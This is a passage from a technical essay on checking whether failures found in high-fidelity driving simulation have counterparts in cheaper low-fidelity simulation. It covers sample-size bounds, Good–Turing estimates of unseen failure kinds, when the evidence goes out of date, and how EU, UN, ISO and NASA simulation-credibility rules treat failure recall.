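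The test somewhat favors the low-fidelity simulator, because step 4 starts the search where high-fidelity failures are known to be, and in normal use engineers don't have that information. They can measure how much this matters by running their complete transfer method from scratch, without the list from step 2. If the list contains 40 kinds of failure and the method finds 24 of them, it has reached 60%. If the method finds far fewer kinds than have low-fidelity counterparts, it needs a better search. If it already finds nearly all of those with counterparts, it can improve only with a better simulator.

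When a high-fidelity failure has no low-fidelity counterpart, engineers can replace the parts of the low-fidelity simulator one at a time to find which simplification is responsible. Sorting the unmatched failures by mechanism helps them decide where to start. If 10% of failures are unmatched and they involve many mechanisms, the search budget may have been too small, but if they are all skids, the problem is probably in the tyre model.

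### How many failures the test needs

Let m be the share of high-fidelity failures that have no low-fidelity counterpart. If engineers sample n high-fidelity failures independently at random and all of them have a counterpart, they can be 95% confident that m is at most about 3/n, as in random audits. The exact limit is the value of m at which the probability of such a sample, (1 − m)^n, is 5%.

| Missing share to rule out | Failures needed | Hifi runs, at one failure per 1,000 | Time on one machine at 30 seconds per run |
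|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% | 29 | 29,000 | 10 days |
| Over 5% | 59 | 59,000 | 20 days |
| Over 1% | 299 | 299,000 | 104 days |

These numbers assume that every sampled failure has a counterpart. If one has none, engineers need to sample 93 failures instead of 59 to rule out that more than 5% of failures lack a counterpart. If two have none, they need 124.

The failures must also be independent. A search that finds one collision often then finds dozens of slight variations of it. If 59 failures are all versions of five collisions, the sample is closer to five failures than to 59. Even if all five have counterparts, that rules out only a missing share above 45%.

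Finally, m weights failures by frequency rather than harm, so a missing share of 5% could consist of scraped bumpers or of every fatal collision.

### The cost of the evidence

Testing transfer directly requires the many high-fidelity runs that engineers use low-fidelity simulation to avoid. With 59,000 high-fidelity runs and 59 failures, they could skip low-fidelity simulation and estimate the failure rate to within about 25%.

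The circularity is exact for plain sampling. If high-fidelity runs fail with probability f, and a share m of those failures have no low-fidelity counterpart, then a run produces such a failure with probability m × f. Ruling out a share as large as m takes about 3/m failures, and collecting those takes about 3/(m × f) high-fidelity runs. Ruling out any event of probability m × f directly takes the same number of runs. More runs are needed when the software fails less often. At one failure per million runs, collecting the 59 failures needed to rule out a 5% share would take about 59 million runs, or 56 years on one machine.

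One answer is that engineers do these runs once and then use the result many times. If the evidence remained valid for 50 versions of the software, 59,000 runs would come to 1,180 per version. However, new software versions are among the things that can invalidate the evidence.

Engineers can also collect failures faster by searching in hifi instead of sampling at random. At the rate Sorokin and colleagues' hifi search found failures in the pedestrian tests, collecting 59 would take about 280 tests, or a little over two hours. But those failures are neither independent nor typical. Running 59 separate searches and drawing one failure at random from each would make them independent. The resulting limit would apply to the mix of failures this search finds, which may differ from the mix in traffic. For example, a search that favours pedestrian collisions would collect few skids.

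Older software is another source of failures. If last year's version fails once in 50 runs, collecting 59 failures takes about 2,950 runs, or one day. Engineers could also weaken the current version on purpose, for example by delaying its brakes. But the failures of crude software tend to transfer well, so the missing share could be 5% for the old version and much higher for the new one.

Real incidents are another source of failures found without lofi. A company with cars on the road can try to reconstruct each collision in its lofi simulator and count the ones it cannot reproduce, even after searching nearby scenarios. The reference is then reality rather than the hifi simulator. The sample is biased toward failures that lofi misses, because the company has presumably fixed many of the failures that lofi revealed before release. It is therefore a good guide to how much lofi can still find,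 but not to how useful lofi was during development.

### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen

A list of known failures also contains information about unknown ones. In 1953, the statistician I. J. Good published a method, which Good credited to Alan Turing, for estimating how likely the next observation is to belong to a kind not seen before. If f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once among n observations, the *Good–Turing estimate* is

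P(next one is of a new kind) ≈ f₁/n.

To see why, we can imagine any one of the n failures coming last. It would have been of a new kind only if no other failure in the list was of the same kind, which is true of exactly f₁ of them.

Suppose engineers sort 60 independently sampled high-fidelity failures into 11 kinds. Five kinds occur 25, 15, 8, 4 and 2 times, and the other six occur once each. Dividing the number of kinds seen only once by the total number of failures gives 6/60, so an estimated 10% of future failures will be of kinds the engineers have never seen. A standard approximation puts the standard error at 4.5 percentage points, so the true figure could well be as high as 19%. If the car fails in one run out of 1,000, the 10% estimate means that unseen kinds cause a failure in about one run out of 10,000.

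If all 60 observed failures have a counterpart, the 3/n limit allows at most 5% of all failures to lack one. This is consistent with 10% of failures being of unseen kinds, because unseen kinds may have counterparts too. Each of the six kinds that occurred once was new when it appeared, and each had a counterpart.

The Good–Turing estimate becomes more important when engineers use the failures to improve lofi. Suppose 12 of the 60 failures have no counterpart, and the engineers add tyres and detection delays until all 60 have one. They can no longer apply the 3/n limit, because they built the simulator to reproduce those failures. The Good–Turing estimate still applies to the original list, so about 10% of future failures will be of kinds that the engineers did not use to improve lofi. They need a fresh sample of failures to measure what share the improved simulator still misses.

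The estimate rests on several assumptions:

- **Independent sampling from a fixed distribution.** A search that avoids failures it has already found produces many kinds that occur once, which inflates the estimate. A search that stays near its first success does the opposite.
- **Kinds defined in advance.** If engineers label every failure "collision", there is only one kind and the estimate is zero. If they treat every failure as unique, it is 100%.
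- **A complete hifi simulator.** If the hifi simulator has no ice, no failure on ice will ever appear in the list, and the estimate does not cover it.

It also estimates how often unseen kinds of failure occur in total, but not how many kinds there are. If they make up a tenth of future failures, that tenth could include one new kind or a thousand.

### When the evidence lapses

A missing share describes one version of the software, in one set of operating conditions, in one pair of simulators. When any of these changes, engineers can keep only part of the evidence:

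| What changed | What they can keep | What they have to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Lofi simulator | The list of hifi failures | The search for counterparts |
| Hifi simulator | The scenarios, as starting points | The hifi runs, and the sampling of failures if verdicts change |
| Tested software | The scenarios, as regression tests | The sampling of failures and the search for counterparts |
| Operating conditions | Results for conditions that still apply | The sampling in new conditions |

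A change to the low-fidelity simulator is the easiest to handle, because the high-fidelity failures remain valid and most of the new runs are fast. If the low-fidelity simulator is a learned world model, retraining it counts as a change, even if the average scores stay the same.

New software can invalidate the evidence even when both simulators stay the same, particularly if engineers improve the software by fixing lofi failures, because lofi then becomes less useful for finding the failures that remain. Suppose a car has 100 equally common kinds of hifi failure, and 60 of them have a counterpart in lofi. The engineers use lofi to find and fix 54 of those 60. Of the 46 kinds that remain, only 6 have a counterpart, so the share without one has risen from 40% to 87%.

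Operating conditions matter because they determine which omitted variables affect the system. Suppose engineers have shown that at most 5% of a car's failures in a warm city lack a counterpart in the low-fidelity simulation. They then move the car to a city where a fifth of its failures happen on ice, which the simulation does not model. If none of the failures on ice has a counterpart and the 5% limit still holds for the others, as many as 24% of failures could lack one (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05).

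Rerunning the old failures after each change is easy, but it can only show that something has got worse. If all 59 old scenarios now pass in high fidelity, the engineers have fixed those failures, but they have no evidence about whether any failures in the new version transfer.

### What official frameworks require

In the European Union, manufacturers need *type approval*, an official confirmation that a vehicle type meets the rules, before they can sell fully automated vehicles. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for the driving system and includes a credibility assessment for simulation tools. It lists five properties: what the tool can do, how accurate it is, how sound its data and algorithms are, what training its users need, and whether it suits the vehicle and its operating conditions. Among other things, the manufacturer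 must

- justify its modelling assumptions and explain how they limit the tool;
- choose measures for comparing simulation with reality, and justify the tolerated difference for the purpose of the test;
- estimate the uncertainty that comes from the inputs, the parameters and the structure of the model, and add safety margins where necessary;
- store every version of the tool that produced data for certification.

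The regulation suggests measures including detection rates, positions, speeds, time to collision and the moment when braking begins. Failure recall is not among them, and nothing else in the assessment requires it. A simulator with no tyre model could match a real car on all of these measures on dry, gentle roads. The regulation does require manufacturers to validate the tool in enough scenarios that it will perform the same way in others, but it does not specify how to show this.

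Some provisions come closer to a test for missed failures. Manufacturers should quantify the uncertainty in the model's structure, for example by comparing different modelling approaches where possible, and the approval authority may physically test the complete tool. The list of measures is also open-ended, so a manufacturer could choose failure recall. An authority could argue that a tolerance for position errors is not justified when the test is meant to find failures. The safety margins would catch some displaced failures, but no reasonable margin would reveal a skid in a simulator that does not model tyres.

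Manufacturers may also validate the sensor models and the vehicle model separately, without testing them together. This could miss a collision that happens only when detection is slightly late and the brakes are slightly weak, each within its own tolerance. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) compares five credibility frameworks, including this regulation, and finds that all five are designed for standalone models. It calls the EU rules "general and qualitative".

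The regulation partly addresses the problem of evidence going out of date. Manufacturers must record changes between versions of a tool, trace results to the version that produced them and maintain the documentation for as long as they use the tool. But they may carry over results from earlier assessments, and the regulation gives no test for when a change invalidates them. In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added requirements for automated valet parking, in preparation for approving such vehicles in unlimited numbers, but left the credibility assessment unchanged.

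The United Nations' vehicle standards forum adopted a binding regulation and a global technical regulation for automated driving in June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria, and manufacturers must show through simulation, track tests and real driving that their system poses no unreasonable risk. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027.

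These rules grew out of earlier UN guidelines on safety requirements and test methods. A July 2024 proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2024), would turn those guidelines into provisions on the credibility of virtual testing. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), later drafts relied more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after release than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, similarly describes the draft global regulation as an alternative to explicit performance metrics. A fixed minimum for failure recall would fit poorly with that approach, but a manufacturer could well include measured failure recall in its safety case.

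GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes a recent proposal to have manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. This would help engineers decide where to look for missed failures, though a list of limitations doesn't show which ones matter.

The European Commission also proposed an explanation of the tests that assessors use to confirm a manufacturer's claims. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), assessors may run these tests virtually, within the scope and capability of the toolchain. If they use the manufacturer's own simulator, their tests will miss the same failures as the manufacturer's tests.

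In November 2026, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 34506. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* describes it as the first international scheme for qualifying virtual test environments. The scheme covers the simulator's performance, how its makers developed it and how engineers use it. Manufacturers can use it to support their evidence under the UN rules. The UN's guidance on evidence is still a draft. GlobalAutoRegs reports that credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins remain open issues in separate talks about replacing physical tests with virtual ones in other vehicle regulations.

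NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, is older and more general. NASA issued it in 2008, after the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. During that flight, engineers estimated the damage from foam with a model whose test data covered only much smaller debris. The standard's original scale grades a model from 0 to 4 on eight factors, including validation, the origin of its input data and the robustness of its results. For validation, the top grade requires agreement with real-world data. NASA most recently revised the standard in 2024. It calls for decision-makers to consider the consequences of a wrong result, which is a good reason to worry about missed failures, but it does not require failure recall either. A model could agree closely with data from a hundred normal flights and still omit a failure that occurs on the next one.

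Both the EU and the UN rules rely on reports from the road to catch what testing missed. The EU regulation requires manufacturers to report safety-critical events without delay and to show every year that the system's record is consistent with the safety assessment made before its release. Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that the EU framework leaves the uncertainties unresolved during type approval and keeps adjusting the technology and the rules after release, with the public as test subjects. The reports could at least provide a growing list of failures that nobody found by simulation, but the regulation does not require manufacturers to publish how many of these failures their simulators could have produced.

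### How much evidence exists

Lambertenghi and colleagues examined 235 peer-reviewed studies of simulators for driving tests, all published since 2018. Of these, 76% are meant to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, mostly by improving scenarios, other road users or perception. Only the 61 studies mentioned earlier, or 26%, use more than one family of metrics, such as sensor data and safety outcomes.

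Engineers can use metrics from several families to investigate whether better sensor data changes the verdicts, but Lambertenghi and colleagues stress that reporting the metrics together does not establish that link. Suppose a new LiDAR model halves the error in measured distances, and collisions in simulation become more common. Either the LiDAR model or a change in the simulated traffic could be the cause, and engineers would have to vary one at a time to find out.

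The count of 61 studies does not show how many measured failure recall. It would include a study that compared images and speeds but exclude one that compared only collisions, even though measuring failure recall requires comparing collisions. The mapping also covers only gaps between simulation and reality, so it does not show how many studies compare two simulators.

Lambertenghi and colleagues also separate the real-world data used to build a simulator from the data used to evaluate it. A simulator built from laser scans of real streets can look well supported even if its makers never compared its results with real tests. The mapping therefore records whether each of the six parts of a test set-up was real, simulated or a mixture, for both the method and the reference. More real parts do not necessarily make the evidence stronger, since a real car on an empty track is a good reference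 for braking distances but a poor one for pedestrian behaviour.

### From finding bugs to claiming safety

How much evidence engineers need depends on what they want to do with lofi:

| Use | Evidence about transfer |
|---|---|
| Finding bugs | Each reported failure recurs in hifi |
| Ranking software versions | Lofi and hifi rank a range of versions in the same order, and lofi catches a similar share of each version's failures |
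| Estimating risk | An upper limit on the missing share, from independently sampled hifi failures and for the current software, conditions and simulators |
| Claiming safety | An upper limit on how often missed failures occur, or a proof that lofi errs only towards failure, together with evidence that connects hifi to the road |

Finding bugs requires the least evidence of transfer. A method that finds only a tenth of high-fidelity failures is still worth using if it finds them quickly. High agreement rates and similar trajectories between low and high fidelity are useful here because they suggest that engineers won't waste much time on spurious failures.

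Low-fidelity simulation can miss many failures and still rank versions of a system correctly, provided it misses about the same share for each version. Suppose version A fails in 20 of 1,000 high-fidelity scenarios and version B in 40. If low-fidelity simulation reproduces half of A's failures and a tenth of B's, it shows 10 failures for A and 4 for B, and the engineers release B, the worse version. This kind of error is most likely when a new version changes something that low-fidelity simulation leaves out, such as the detector. A correlation between low- and high-fidelity results, measured on versions that differ only in their planning software, doesn't show that the ranking will still be correct when the detector changes.

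Engineers can correct a risk estimate for the share of failures that have no low-fidelity counterpart. If failures with a counterpart occur in 10 of every 10,000 runs and at most 5% of all failures lack one, the total is at most about 10.5 in 10,000. If the limit is 45%, the total could be about 18 in 10,000. The correction assumes that the method samples failures with counterparts fairly, because a search can miss a failure even when it has a counterpart.

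A safety claim needs a limit on how often failures with no low-fidelity counterpart occur, because even a small share of all failures can be too many. If a car fails in one run out of 1,000 and at most 5% of those failures lack a counterpart, such failures could still occur once in 20,000 runs. To lower the limit to one in a million, engineers would need either about 3 million plain high-fidelity runs with no such failure or a low-fidelity model proven to include every behavior the high-fidelity simulator can produce. Either limit would apply only to the simulator, and engineers would still need track tests and road data to extend it to a real car.
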